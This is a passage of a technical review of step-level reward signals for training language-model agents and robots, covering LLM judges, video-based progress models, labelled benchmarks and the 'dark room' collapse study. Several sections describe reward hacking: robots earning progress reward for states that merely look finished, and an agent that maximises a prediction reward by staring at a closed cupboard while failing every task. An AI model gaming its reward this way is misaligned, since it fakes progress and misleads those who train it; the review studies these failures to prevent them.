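Judges are most valuable when every attempt fails. In the first iteration of DM-PRM training, 9 of 16 ALFWorld groups and 14 of 16 WebShop groups contained no success. In such groups, SCPO has no successful attempt to match against and iStar has no pair to learn from, but a judge can still score useful steps above useless ones. In the nine ALFWorld groups, visits to new places and steps that opened or handled an object made up 21% of all steps but 93% of the top tenth by credit. This ability to learn from failed groups probably explains much of DM-PRM's speed. GRPO with DM-PRM reached 80% validation success after 70 iterations, while GiGPO needed 120 and plain GRPO did not reach it in 150.

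Every environment needs its own question, so a person still designs the reward. For WebShop, Fan and colleagues chose among four wordings by testing them on scripted attempts with known good and bad steps. They also added notes to the log because the site does not report clicks that do nothing. A different wording for ALFWorld, which also credited useful returns to places already visited, lowered success in unseen rooms from 82.9% to 77.1% in one run of 60 iterations. Writing one question still takes far less effort than labelling the steps of the thousands of tasks it covers.

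A harder objection to dismiss is that Fan and colleagues do not know what Jev 1.13 was trained on. ALFWorld and WebShop have been public for years, so it may have seen similar tasks, and its scores could be worse in a company's private software. Its training may also have used human labels, in which case DM-PRM is label-free only in the weak sense. Sun and colleagues partly address the concern about unfamiliar software, since their judge's training examples all came from Chrome and its scores still improved agents in five other applications. A team with new software could also check a few dozen steps by hand and compare the results with the judge's scores.

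The most serious problem is probably that a judge can misread the same kind of step every time, so its errors, unlike GRPO's, may not average out. If it scores a useful action 0.1 too low and σ is 0.20, that action loses 0.5 of credit in every group, no matter how many attempts are collected. Asking the same model again may not help either. The consensus filter that Wei and colleagues use removes labels that the model gives inconsistently but keeps mistakes that it repeats. Gadetsky and colleagues found a related failure when they scored solutions together. The joint score could be highest when every solution was assigned the same error position, regardless of where the errors were, so they had to add a correction.

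DM-PRM may contain an error of this kind. Its ALFWorld question discourages returning to places the agent has already searched, which a task with two objects can require. Adding DM-PRM to GiGPO lowered success on two-object tasks in seen rooms from 81.1% to 67.8%. This could be chance, because the runs varied widely and GRPO with DM-PRM beat GiGPO on two-object tasks in unseen rooms. When some attempts in a group succeed, the outcome reward limits the damage from such an error because it still favours those attempts, but when every attempt fails, nothing in the group can correct the judge.

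Using a general model as the judge could add a few hundred dollars to the cost of a full training run, which a team might well pay if the model judged more accurately. Scoring 128 ALFWorld attempts with DM-PRM took about ten seconds and cost about $0.12, or less than $20 for a full run of 150 iterations. The agent learned to finish tasks sooner, so the whole run took less time than one with plain GRPO. On four sets of tasks with labelled errors, Claude Sonnet 5 cost between $10.70 and $27.20 per 1,000 tasks as a judge, compared with $0.06 to $0.73 for Jev. At those prices, judging the 19,200 attempts in a full run would cost roughly $200 to $520 with Claude, and more if the logs were longer. The comparison covers price and speed but not which judge finds more of the errors.

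## Progress rewards for robots from video

A robot arm keeps no log of named actions for a judge to read, but cameras usually record what it does. In a video of a successful attempt, later frames are nearly always closer to the goal than earlier ones, so elapsed time gives every frame a free progress label. If the video has T frames, frame t gets the label t/T. A model trained on many such videos learns to estimate progress from images and an instruction, and a robot in training can then earn the change in that estimate at each step. (A robot's step is a short stretch of movement, usually about a second or less.)

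Suppose a robot takes 20 seconds to put a mug on a shelf.

| Second | What happens | Time label |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | The gripper closes beside the mug and misses | 0.20 |
| 10 | A second try lifts the mug | 0.50 |
| 14 | The arm has not moved for four seconds | 0.70 |
| 20 | The mug stands on the shelf | 1.00 |

The label rises by 0.20 during the pause, and the missed grasp also counts as progress. These errors partly average out because pauses and retries occur in different places in different videos, but a pause that every demonstrator makes does not average out. Time labels are worse for failed attempts. If the arm drops the mug at second 16 and then moves its empty gripper to the shelf, the label still climbs from 0.80 to 1. Designers therefore usually apply time labels only to successful videos.

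People have also labeled progress by hand. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026), a survey, cites reward sketching, a 2020 method in which people drew progress curves over videos. In 2017, Sermanet and colleagues had already used the timing of video frames instead of such labels. Their time-contrastive networks represent images so that two camera views of the same moment are close together and different moments of a video are further apart. Later methods used value-based pretraining. VIP (2022) learned a representation in which the distance to a picture of the goal works like a value function, and LIV (2023) extended this to goals described in words. Other methods need no reward training. GVL (2024) prompts a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, to estimate the progress in each frame, and TOPReward (2026) uses the probability that such a model assigns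 to the answer that the task is complete.

### Why training on successes inflates the scores

Progress models often give high scores to states that look right but are physically wrong. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, describe a robot that pours nuts from a cup and spills some of them outside the plate. GVL and a trained model called ReWiND both kept raising the reward during the spill. In another video, a robot lifts a lid and knocks it into a bowl, which the instruction had forbidden. All three models tested gave high rewards.

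A model trained only on successes is likely to make this error. In successful pouring videos, the arm always moves over the plate, the cup tips and the nuts land on the plate. The model can predict elapsed time from the arm's position as well as from the nuts, so training does not penalise it for using the arm. Only failures show the arm in position without nuts on the plate, and the training data contains no failures. A robot in training tries many movements and repeats those that earn reward, so it is likely to find such states.

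The models make more errors on harder tasks. Tian and colleagues compared the models' rankings of real attempts with human evaluators' rankings. The models ordered 72% to 77% of pairs correctly when the task was to pick up and place an object, but only 52% to 62% when it involved using a tool, compared with 50% for guessing.

ReWiND tries to supply the missing failures by altering successful videos, for example by playing part of them backwards. Its training minimises

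$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[\left(r_t-\frac{t}{T}\right)^2+\left(r_t^-\right)^2\right]$$

where $r_t$ is the score for frame t of the original and $r_t^-$ the score for frame t of the altered copy. The model learns that undoing work is bad. But a reversed pouring video shows nuts rising back into the cup, never nuts on the table. Real failures seem to be better material. When the team added videos of them to GVL's prompt, its rankings moved closer to people's and it made fewer costly false-positive errors.

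### Matching one successful video

RARM needs one successful video of the task. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RARM*, cut it into overlapping clips of five frames and label each clip $r_j$ with its position $\pi_j$, from 0 to 1. A comparison model g scores the robot's latest clip $c_t$ against all of them. The best match, $j^*$, updates the progress estimate only if it is both confident and further along than before:

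$$p_t=\begin{cases}\pi_{j^*} & \text{if } g(c_t,r_{j^*})\ge\delta_{j^*} \text{ and } \pi_{j^*}>p_{t-1}\\ p_{t-1} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The reward is 1 if $p_t$ rises and 0 otherwise. To set the threshold δ, the program compares the reference video with itself, finds the best score each clip can reach, and subtracts 0.5. A robot that moves an empty gripper to the shelf may look like the end of the reference video, but if the threshold works, the match is too weak to earn a reward.

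The comparison model learns from ordinary videos of people, animals and vehicles. Training raises its score for clips from the same part of a video and lowers it for clips from other parts, clips from other videos, and clips from the same part played backwards.

Because progress never falls, a robot cannot earn more by dropping the mug and picking it up again. It keeps the reward it earned before the drop, however, so the method lacks the guarantee of potential-based shaping. Each rise in progress also adds a reward of 1 regardless of its size, so a slow attempt that matches every reference clip earns more than a fast one that skips some. In simulation, a penalty of 0.5 per step and a success reward of 5 counteract this advantage.

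The team trained simulated arms from scratch on nine tasks from two benchmarks, MetaWorld and LIBERO. On the long LIBERO tasks, such as putting a mug in a microwave and closing the door, arms trained with RARM's rewards reached 95.6% success. The rate was 48.8% with Robometer, a general-purpose reward model trained on progress labels and comparisons between attempts, and 45.1% with GVL. When the researchers pushed the arm 20 centimetres off course mid-attempt, success fell to 48.2% with RARM and 23.7% with Robometer. Some training attempts on LIBERO started from the middle of a demonstration, which is much easier to do in a simulator than on a real robot.

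The real-robot experiments started from π0, a general robot model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. A method called DSRL left π0 unchanged and learned to choose the random noise from which π0 generates movements. The table gives the number of successes in 30 tests after 90 training attempts.

| Task | Before training | Success reward only | Robometer | RARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
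| Open a drawer | 10 | 23 | 20 | 29 |
| Pick up an eraser | 5 | 20 | 20 | 25 |
| Hand a container from one arm to the other | 2 | 14 | 5 | 23 |
| Fold a shirt | 2 | 7 | 9 | 25 |

The robot almost never completed all three stages of folding by chance, so the success reward gave it little to learn from. RARM also rewarded partial folds. But step rewards can also hurt, and on the handover task the robot did worse with Robometer's step rewards than with none.

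Yang and colleagues compare the rewards for one successful and one failed folding attempt. With the confidence threshold, the failed attempt earned half as much reward as the successful one, and without it, 1.89 times as much. With Robometer, under the same rule of rewarding only new highs in estimated progress, the failed attempt earned 0.88 times as much as the successful one. One pair of attempts is little evidence, but removing the threshold also slowed learning in two simulated tasks.

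The reference video doesn't have to come from a person. On the real robot, it was a successful attempt by the untrained π0. In one MetaWorld task, a video generator made the reference from a picture of the scene and an instruction, and the robot learned about as well. RARM is less suited to repetitive tasks, where the same view occurs at several levels of progress.

### Predicting the next half-second

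A robot can reach a familiar-looking state by a wrong movement, or stop moving once it is there. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Dream2Reward*, therefore score movements instead of states. Their model takes the instruction and about a second of video, and predicts how the image would change over the next half-second if the attempt were going well. It works with numerical descriptions of images, so the predicted change is a vector v and the change that actually follows is a vector u. The reward compares their directions and lengths:

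$$m=\exp\left(-\left|\log\frac{\|u\|}{\|v\|}\right|\right),\qquad r=m\cos(u,v)-0.3\,(1-m)$$

The factor m is 1 if the lengths agree and 0.5 if one is twice the other, and the program limits r to between −1 and 1. Some invented values show how this works:

| Movement | cos(u, v) | Length relative to prediction | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifts the mug as predicted | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Lifts it at half the speed | 1 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
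| Pulls at a mug that is stuck | 0 | 0.1 | −0.27 |
| Drops the mug | −0.5 | 3 | −0.37 |

The model trains only on successful videos of people and robots, but it can penalise any kind of failure because any departure from its prediction lowers the reward. The same rule could penalise an unusual route that works. After a robot drops an object, the model must predict a successful continuation from a state that few successful videos contain. In one example, the reward rose again when a robot recovered from a missed grasp, but the method depends on such predictions being sound in general.

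The team scored 400 real attempts, of which 166 failed. A randomly chosen success had a higher average reward than a randomly chosen failure 95% of the time, compared with 93% for Robometer and 41% for Robo-Dopamine, a model that estimates relative progress between two states. However, people controlled the robot in 200 of the 234 successes and in none of the failures, so a model could score well just by detecting whether a person was controlling the robot.

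Training results are more informative. In two LIBERO tasks, closing a drawer and closing a microwave, robots trained with Dream2Reward succeeded almost every time, while those trained with Robo-Dopamine solved neither task. In the microwave task, the top fifth of Robo-Dopamine checkpoints by reward had a true success rate of 0.5%, compared with 100% for Dream2Reward. Zhang and colleagues did not rerun Robometer in this experiment.

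In a real-robot experiment, a policy was fine-tuned on 50 demonstrations per task, and 50 of its own attempts were recorded. Each reward model scored this fixed collection, and a critic trained on the scores guided the policy. Over four tasks, including putting a cucumber on a plate and a package in a bag, the policy succeeded in 69 of 200 tests with Dream2Reward, 56 with Robometer, 45 with Robo-Dopamine and 34 without guidance. Dream2Reward's gain over the unguided policy is clear, but its lead over Robometer could be due to chance.

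### Learning from the robot's own failures

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies*, replace progress with the probability of success. Their model, eVTA0, estimates it from the instruction and five recent frames. It needs a collection of the robot's own attempts, good and bad, with a success or failure mark at the end of each. As in AgentPRM, the final target is the outcome z, and earlier targets come from a slowly updated copy of the model:

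$$y_t=\begin{cases}z & \text{at the last frame}\\ \hat p_{\text{copy}}(\text{frames up to } t+1) & \text{at earlier frames}\end{cases}$$

This works because the current probability of success is the average of the probabilities that may follow. If the chance is 60% now and is equally likely to become 90% or 30% a moment later, the average is still 60%.

A simpler method trains the model to predict the outcome of an attempt directly from each frame. Both methods have the same correct answer on average, but the simpler one gives every frame of a successful attempt a target of 1, even frames that show mistakes. On LIBERO, its scores had a correlation of 0.37 with the order of frames in successful videos, compared with 0.84 for eVTA0. It was slightly more accurate than eVTA0 at predicting the outcome from the last frame, so eVTA0's advantage is in the middle of the attempt, where step rewards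 are needed.

An empty gripper above the shelf now gets a low score if the collection contains attempts that failed this way. The team gathered 1,600 attempts for each benchmark, including 710 failures. They also gave failed attempts partial credit if a separate video model rated them as similar to successful ones, which could bring back some of the old error.

The robot receives $\hat p-1$ at each step, a penalty equal to the estimated chance of failure. This reward depends on the value of the state reached rather than the change in value. Adding up such rewards can favour a worse route, as Jia and colleagues showed for Q-values with a counterexample. For example, a robot that waits in a state with an estimated 95% chance of success loses only 0.05 per step.

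Even so, the reward worked well in simulation. Wu and colleagues trained a general robot policy with GRPO for 6,400 attempts on each of LIBERO's four groups of tasks, and success rose by 5.4 to 13.8 percentage points. In the group with the longest tasks, success rose by 10.8 points with eVTA0 and 2.2 points with a handcrafted reward, but fell by 1.4 points with success rewards alone and 13.8 points with Robometer.

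On a real arm, two rounds of training raised success from 32 to 42 of 50 tests for picking a carrot off a moving conveyor, and from 30 to 43 of 50 for placing one shuttlecock on another. The team updated eVTA0 with 50 new attempts between the rounds. A version trained once on all 100 attempts succeeded in 36 and 39 tests, respectively, so updating may have helped, though the differences are small. The experiment did not test success rewards alone, so it does not show how much the step rewards contributed. The reward model used no demonstrations, but the starting policies had learned from 20 for the carrot task and 60 for the shuttlecock task.

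### Making failures in simulation

A simulator can produce failures without damaging anything, and it records when they happen. *DenseReward* (Fang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) divides a task into five phases: reach, grasp, lift, move and place. The simulator detects the boundaries between phases, for example when the object leaves the table. To cause failures, a program turns off collision avoidance, shifts the point where the gripper closes, or twists the arm while it carries an object. The progress label rises until the collision, miss or drop, and then decays. In a recovery, the label falls at the collision and rises again afterwards.

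The simulation produced 12,481 attempts, and existing datasets brought the total to 26,579. DenseReward, a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters, learned to predict the labels from the current frame and two earlier ones. Its average error on test attempts was 0.081, compared with 0.131 when the team left out the failures and 0.230 for RoboReward-8B, the best competing model. The comparison with RoboReward-8B favours DenseReward because only DenseReward learned this way of labelling. On attempts from DROID, a dataset of real robots, DenseReward's error was 0.259, although the other models were worse there too.

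DenseReward needs no demonstration for a new task, but it can only be expected to recognise failures like those in its data. Only 255 of the simulated attempts show a recovery, and the five phases suit picking up an object much better than folding a shirt.

In simulated LIBERO training, Fang and colleagues added predicted progress to the success reward, scaling the progress reward so that it totaled at most about 1 per full attempt, the same as the reward for success. The robots did as well as or somewhat better than those trained on success alone. On a real arm, they used DSRL with a reward of predicted progress minus 1 at each step. Compared with DSRL alone, success rose from 60% to 80% for stacking cups and from 40% to 70% for putting a ball in a basket. Each policy was tested only ten times, so these gains amount to two and three more successes, which is far weaker evidence than RARM's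 shirt-folding result.

### The strongest general-purpose models

General-purpose reward models are meant to score any robot task from video and an instruction. *RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, October 2026) is a benchmark that tests them on 35 two-armed tasks, 20 of them with real robots. One test plays a successful video forwards and then backwards. A model that only tracks elapsed time would score 100 on the forward half and −100 on the backward half, an average of zero. The table shows selected models that received no demonstration.

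| Model | Overall | Forward video | Forward and backward | Failure and recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flora | 53.0 | 94.2 | 83.4 | 15.6 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 48.3 | 98.5 | 96.2 | 12.8 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 41.9 | 93.3 | 88.5 | 4.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 38.0 | 84.4 | 81.4 | −2.2 |
| Robometer | 32.8 | 86.1 | 89.4 | 5.3 |
| TOPReward, 32 billion parameters | 20.0 | 93.6 | 25.3 | −10.8 |

TOPReward does almost as well as Flora on forward videos, but its scores mostly keep rising when the video runs backwards. GPT-6.1 Sol rarely makes this error, so the strongest models' scores reflect more than elapsed time.

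All the models are weak on failure and recovery. In one part of that test, the score must fall when something goes wrong and rise during the repair, then keep rising if the repair works or fall if it does not. In other attempts, the robot continues without a repair, and the score must not recover. Flora met all the conditions in 26.5% of cases and GPT-6.1 Sol in 32.5%. Liu and colleagues found that several models, including Flora, detected attempted repairs more often than they detected that a repair had failed. Among models that received one demonstration, ProcVLM had the best overall score, 32.7, while Robo-Dopamine 2.0 scored highest on failure and recovery, with 17.3.

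Flora's training included partial successes and poor actions, which fits the case for collecting failures. *FLORA* (2026) reports that the model's average error against human ratings on a 1-to-5 scale was 0.40 points, compared with 0.55 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.67 for RoboReward. Flora also mistakenly labels about 11% of normal steps as failures.

The leaderboard includes none of the four designs described above. All four teams compared their designs with Robometer, but none compared them with Flora or GPT-6.1 Sol, which now rank well above it. Their results therefore do not show whether a specialised design still beats the best general model.

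## Testing the signal and adding it to training

A team can test a step score on recorded attempts before starting a training run. If the environment records milestones, the score should rise when the agent reaches one. ProgRM's measure of error at key steps is a test of this kind, although it favoured the model that had learned from the same milestones. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) describes how repeated checkpoints in long command-line tasks show whether progress continues, stalls or is lost. Progress labels that can never fall, such as those mined from recipes, would miss lost progress.

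Some apparent milestones are poor predictors of success. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) followed an agent through 500 software-repair tasks and tracked the share of files changed in the correct fix that the agent had touched so far. This share predicted success only weakly, and not at all before step 20.

### Benchmarks with labelled steps

Most environments don't record milestones, so researchers have paid people to label steps in recorded attempts. A team that uses these labels only for testing can still train without human labels.

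The benchmarks test step-level judgment in different ways. *Web-Shepherd* (2025) measures how often a model ranks the right action first among five candidates on a web page. *CUARewardBench* (2025) tests how well a model classifies key actions by agents operating desktop software as correct or incorrect. *ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) pairs a correct tool call with a plausible wrong one. For *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) had two people label each step of 1,000 attempts at research, tool-use and customer-service tasks. A step gets +1 if it helps, 0 if it is neutral or exploratory, and −1 if it is wrong or harmful. The two labellers agreed on 89.1% of steps. In *SeekJudge*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) introduced CUAStepBench, which labels every step of computer-use attempts across 177 applications as correct or incorrect.

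*Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (Shang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the best result on CUARewardBench. Its critic divides an attempt into groups of steps that serve the same subgoal. It scores each step within its group and each group within the whole task, and multiplies the two scores. The underlying model reached 67.3% and 70.8% with two standard prompts, and 81.3% with this procedure.

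| Benchmark | Labelled material | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| CUARewardBench | 346 key actions | 81.3% correct |
| ToolPRMBench | 984 pairs of actions | 78.6% correct |
| AgentProcessBench | 8,509 steps | 81.6% of steps correct; first error found in 65.8% of attempts |
| CUAStepBench | 5,634 steps | F1 of 45.7 on incorrect steps |

(F1 combines the share of flagged steps that really are wrong with the share of wrong steps that the judge flags. None of these results includes the strongest models of late 2026, which would probably score higher.)

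Accuracy can be misleading when most steps have the same label. Going by the published averages, about 63% of the steps in AgentProcessBench are labeled +1, so a judge that approved every step would be more accurate than eight of the eleven open models tested. In CUAStepBench, only about 500 steps are wrong, so the same judge would be 91% accurate without finding any errors. Shang and colleagues' critic found 57.2% of the errors there, but only 30.6% of the steps it flagged were errors.

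The top score on ToolPRMBench also needs a caveat, because it belongs to a 4-billion-parameter model trained on examples from two of the benchmark's four parts. Its lead over the commercial models comes entirely from one of these, BFCL, where it scored 86.4% and GPT-5 scored 44.1%, which is worse than guessing. GPT-5 outscored it on the other three parts. GPT-5's low BFCL score is odd because GPT-5 was one of the three models that checked the labels, so the BFCL labels may follow a convention that the trained model learned. Ready-made PRMs for mathematics and web browsing scored about 50%, the same as guessing.

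AgentProcessBench gives direct evidence of the problem step rewards are meant to solve. In failed attempts, people gave +1 to 47% of the steps in customer-service tasks and 64% in BFCL, but GRPO lowers the probability of all these steps.

The benchmark's labels measure something closer to correctness than to advantage. Once an agent makes an error, every later step that depends on it also gets −1 until the agent corrects the error. The advantage would be negative for the step that caused the error, and about zero for the best action still available afterwards. A perfect estimate of the advantage would therefore be marked wrong on some steps. The share of attempts in which a judge finds the first error is a better guide for training, and it is much lower than the share of steps judged correctly.

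### Good at selecting, bad at training

A score can also help choose among outputs the agent has already produced. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), an agent proposes several actions at each step and a judge picks one before the agent acts, so the environment never has to return to an earlier state. Going from one proposal to nine raised the success rate from 48.7% to 55.7% on TauBench, a customer-service test, and from 49.8% to 54.3% on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks.

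Fan, Chen and colleagues had judges choose one of eight attempts at each GAIA research question. With DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking as the judge, accuracy was 56.6% when it picked an attempt that looked successful and 64.2% when it used the step labels to choose among those attempts. The percentages imply a test of 53 questions, so the gain is about four questions. Li, Yao and colleagues found that models with higher scores on ToolPRMBench chose better in a search over eight candidates, while models scoring below 50% often made the agent worse. They did not train agents with any of these scores.

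A score can be good enough for selection but not for training. For example, *Before the Rollout Ends* ranks unfinished attempts by their scores at the same step number, so that a trainer can stop the unpromising ones early. Over 500 attempts, the average score rose from 0.431 at step 10 to 0.852 at step 100, even though the outcomes of the attempts were the same. This rise doesn't affect the ranking, because adding the same amount to every score at a given step leaves the order unchanged. But if the change in score were used as a step reward, an agent would on average receive 0.42 just for continuing from step 10 to step 100.

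Training also changes the attempts. When the judge's scores are used only to select among eight attempts, the agent that produced them has not been trained on those scores. Once it is, it repeats whatever scored well and so learns to exploit the judge's mistakes. Training also depends on the scores of all the steps, including useful ones in failed attempts, while selection only requires identifying the best attempt.

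### Where the score enters the update

There are four common ways to combine a step score with the outcome:

- *Average it into the outcome reward.* Wan and colleagues add twice the attempt's mean step score to their judge's score for the whole attempt. Every step still gets the same advantage, so this helps to rank attempts but does not locate mistakes.
- *Add it to the rewards before normalisation.* The trainer then computes one mean and one standard deviation from the combined rewards.
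- *Normalise it separately and add it to the advantage.* Shang and colleagues use $A = A^{\text{outcome}} + 0.5\,A^{\text{step}}$, where the second term compares each step with all the steps in the group.
- *Multiply the outcome advantage by it*, as TASPO does with weights that preserve the sign.

If the step reward is added before normalisation, the meaning of its weight depends on the units of the outcome reward. A step reward of 0.1 is 1% of the reward for success in ALFWorld, where that reward is usually 10, but 10% where the reward for success is 1. If the two rewards are normalised separately and then added, a weight of 0.5 means that a step one standard deviation above average gets half as much credit as an attempt one standard deviation above average.

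Normalising the scores separately worked better than adding them first in iStar's WebShop experiment, but it can magnify noise. If all the step scores in a group lie between 0.50 and 0.52, dividing by their standard deviation turns differences of 0.01 into full-sized advantages. DM-PRM's floor of 0.1 prevents this.

One score per step did better than one per token in both iStar and TASPO.

### The dark room

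The most detailed study of what can go wrong is by Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*. It comprises 74 training configurations, and Wang recorded predictions about the results in a public file before the corresponding runs finished. All of them study one step signal. Before each action, the agent writes down what it expects to observe next, such as its location and whether a container will be open. A program compares this with the actual observation and gives a score Φ between 0 and 1. The step reward is the change in that score, multiplied by a small weight λ of 0.1:

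$$r_t = \lambda\,(\Phi_t - \Phi_{t-1})$$

This looks harmless. The changes cancel over an attempt, so the total can never exceed 0.1, and success in ALFWorld pays 10. (The shaping theorem does not apply, because the score depends on the agent's own predictions as well as on the state.)

When trained on the reward with ordinary GRPO, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model improved for the first 25 updates, began to decline at about the 45th, and solved no validation tasks from the 85th onward. By the end, its predictions were perfect, but every attempt ran to the 50-step limit. An agent can predict exactly what it will see next if it keeps looking at the same closed cupboard. The paper's title refers to an old puzzle about theories that describe the brain as minimising surprise: why don't people just sit in a dark room?

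Eleven runs collapsed, across three model sizes and several weights and group sizes. Wang had predicted that larger models would take longer to collapse, but the 8-billion-parameter model reached zero after 65 updates, sooner than the 4-billion-parameter model.

#### Why a tiny reward has a large effect

Take four failed attempts whose prediction rewards add up to 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04. The mean is 0.025 and the standard deviation is 0.0112, so GRPO gives the attempts advantages of −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. Now make the reward ten times smaller. The totals become 0.001, 0.002, 0.003 and 0.004, the standard deviation becomes 0.00112, and the advantages are exactly the same. If all the attempts have the same outcome reward $C$, and attempt $i$ has a total score change of $s_i$, then

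$$\hat A_i = \frac{(C+\lambda s_i)-(C+\lambda\bar s)}{\lambda\,\sigma_s} = \frac{s_i-\bar s}{\sigma_s}$$

and the weight cancels. For comparison, one success worth 10 among three failures gives advantages of +1.73 and −0.58. The gap between success and failure is therefore 2.31, while the gap between the best and worst of the four failures is 2.68. A difference of 0.03 in the prediction reward counts for more than a difference of 10 in the outcome.

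If the trainer subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation, the weight works as intended, because the failures get advantages between −0.015 and +0.015 and the success gets +7.5.

Wang's trainer makes the problem worse by normalising each step's reward across all the steps of the four attempts, up to 4 × 50 = 200 numbers, instead of normalising the four attempts' totals. The largest possible advantage among n numbers is (n − 1)/√n, which is 1.5 for four attempts and about 14 for 200 steps. Wang measured advantages of 5 to 9, which are possible only with the larger pool.

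Pooling also removes the protection that cancelling was supposed to give. For example, if one step in the pool has a reward of +0.1, another has −0.1, and the other 198 have zero, the rewards add up to zero. But their standard deviation is 0.01, and dividing by it gives the two steps advantages of +10 and −10.

The cancellation holds only while the prediction reward varies more within the group than any other component, such as the deduction for invalid actions. That was apparently the case here, since weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 all led to collapse, with advantages of about the same size. The collapse also reinforces itself, because an agent that succeeds less often produces more groups without a success, and in those groups only the prediction reward distinguishes the attempts.

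#### What rescued the agent

Wang then removed the ingredients one at a time. The table gives final success on 140 ALFWorld tasks for the 4-billion-parameter model.

| Prediction reward | Divides by standard deviation | Success |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | 44.1% (mean of three runs) |
| Yes | Yes | 0.7% |
| Yes, but groups without a success are dropped | Yes | 40.7% |
| Yes | No | 52.9% |
| No | No | 57.9% |

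Removing the division brought the agent back from almost zero to 52.9% with the prediction reward, and the same change without the reward gave 57.9%. The nine-point gain over the usual baseline of 44.1% therefore came from the change in normalisation, and the prediction reward contributed nothing measurable. A comparison with the usual baseline alone would have credited the gain to the reward.

The fix only works before a run collapses. Wang removed the division from one run after it had collapsed, and the agent did not recover. Phasing out the reward during the early period of improvement prevented the collapse, but a slower phase-out came too late.

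When random numbers with the same variance replaced the prediction score, success fell to 23.4%, but the agent did not collapse. Noise slows learning, but if the agent can raise a score without doing the task, it can learn to do that instead. Whether the agent collapsed also depended on the training algorithm. With the prediction reward, GiGPO, which also divides by a standard deviation within each group, collapsed, while RLOO, PPO and a method that normalises over the whole batch did not.

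#### The placebo

An alternative is to drop the reward and train the model directly to write the correct description of what it will see. This appeared to work, with success rates of 68.6%, 57.9% and 52.1% in three runs. Wang then replaced the correct descriptions with useless text.

| What the model learned to write | Success in each run |
|---|---|
| The correct description | 68.6%, 57.9%, 52.1% |
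| The correct description of a different step | 81.4%, 67.9% |
| Random words in the same format | 87.1% |
| Random words without the format | 67.9% |
| Nothing extra, but twice as many passes over the data | 48.6% |

Training on nonsense descriptions worked at least as well as training on correct ones, so the additional training evidently stabilised the agent in some way unrelated to understanding its environment. Without these placebos, the gain would have looked like the result of better predictions. Training on the correct descriptions was even risky at 8 billion parameters, where two of three runs fell to zero and the third reached 85.0%.

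#### An early warning

Wang also developed a rule to warn of a coming collapse. It raises an alarm when the randomness of the agent's output has fallen, its prediction accuracy is at least 0.95, and its attempts use at least 95% of the allowed steps. Wang set these thresholds using four collapsed runs. The rule then detected three other collapses 73, 53 and 13 updates in advance, with at most one false alarm among eleven healthy runs. For a different step reward, the equivalent sign would be a reward near its maximum while attempts keep running out of steps.

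All the models belong to one family, and most configurations had only one run. Each run used about a quarter of the usual training, which explains why the baselines are so far below the ALFWorld results in earlier sections. These limits matter for small differences, but not for a fall from 44% to zero that repeated across model sizes and also occurred in WebShop.

### Do step rewards pay for their compute?

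A step reward may improve each update but help less overall than using the same compute for many more ordinary updates. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, with 1,668 training runs on mathematics using six small models. They gave each method the same compute budget, measured once in generated tokens and once in GPU-hours. The token count includes all continuations and discarded samples. The GPU-hours include scoring and model updates, but not evaluation.

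Their main step reward uses Monte Carlo sampling. A program cuts each solution at five points, samples four continuations from each point, and credits each segment with the change in the continuations' success rate across it. The continuations make up 91% of all generated tokens. With a budget of 12.25 million tokens, plain GRPO made 584 updates, compared with 50 for the Monte Carlo version.

| Compared at equal | Monte Carlo reward against plain GRPO |
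|---|---|
| Number of updates | +1.5 points |
| GPU-hours | −7.8 points |
| Generated tokens | −14.3 points |

The gap is smaller when measured in GPU-hours because generating a continuation takes less GPU time than training on it. For the same number of tokens, plain GRPO ran for 0.43 hours and the Monte Carlo version for 0.14. Using one continuation per cut instead of four reduced the gap to 6.8 points at equal tokens and 2.2 at equal time. The team let four variants run for as long as plain GRPO, and none beat it.

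This is a strong argument against Monte Carlo rollouts, but Singh and colleagues also tested a critic that needs none. It uses a simple regression, refitted after each batch of solutions, to predict the chance of success from the model's internal activations. One version credited each segment with the change in predicted success. At equal tokens, it finished 0.4 points behind plain GRPO, which could be due to chance. Another version subtracted the predicted success from the final reward and finished 0.7 points ahead. Fitting the critic added nearly a quarter to the training time, so at equal time the first version was 1.2 points behind plain GRPO and the second was 0.7 points behind.

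The compute needed to fit the critic is only part of the problem. Even in a comparison at equal tokens, which doesn't count that compute, better credit for individual steps added less than one point.

The study also casts doubt on a popular shortcut, checking whether a step reward would push the model in the right direction. On fixed batches, the part of the Monte Carlo update that differs from any reweighting of whole solutions pointed almost the same way as an independent estimate of the best direction, with a cosine of 0.84 (1 means the same direction). Shuffling the rewards within each solution reduced the cosine to about zero, so the test does detect real information. But in a separate experiment with equal numbers of updates, adding the reward with a weight of 0.25 to 1 made no meaningful difference, and a weight of 5 lowered accuracy by 12.4 points. Accuracy in the heavily weighted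 runs fell from 25% to 12% while the cosine stayed above 0.96.

Singh and colleagues found that choosing training problems the model solves about half the time raised one model's accuracy by 1.7 points over plain GRPO with the same number of tokens. When they doubled plain GRPO's learning rate on that model, it did just as well. A gain of one or two points over an untuned baseline is therefore weak evidence for any method.

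### Why other step rewards have helped

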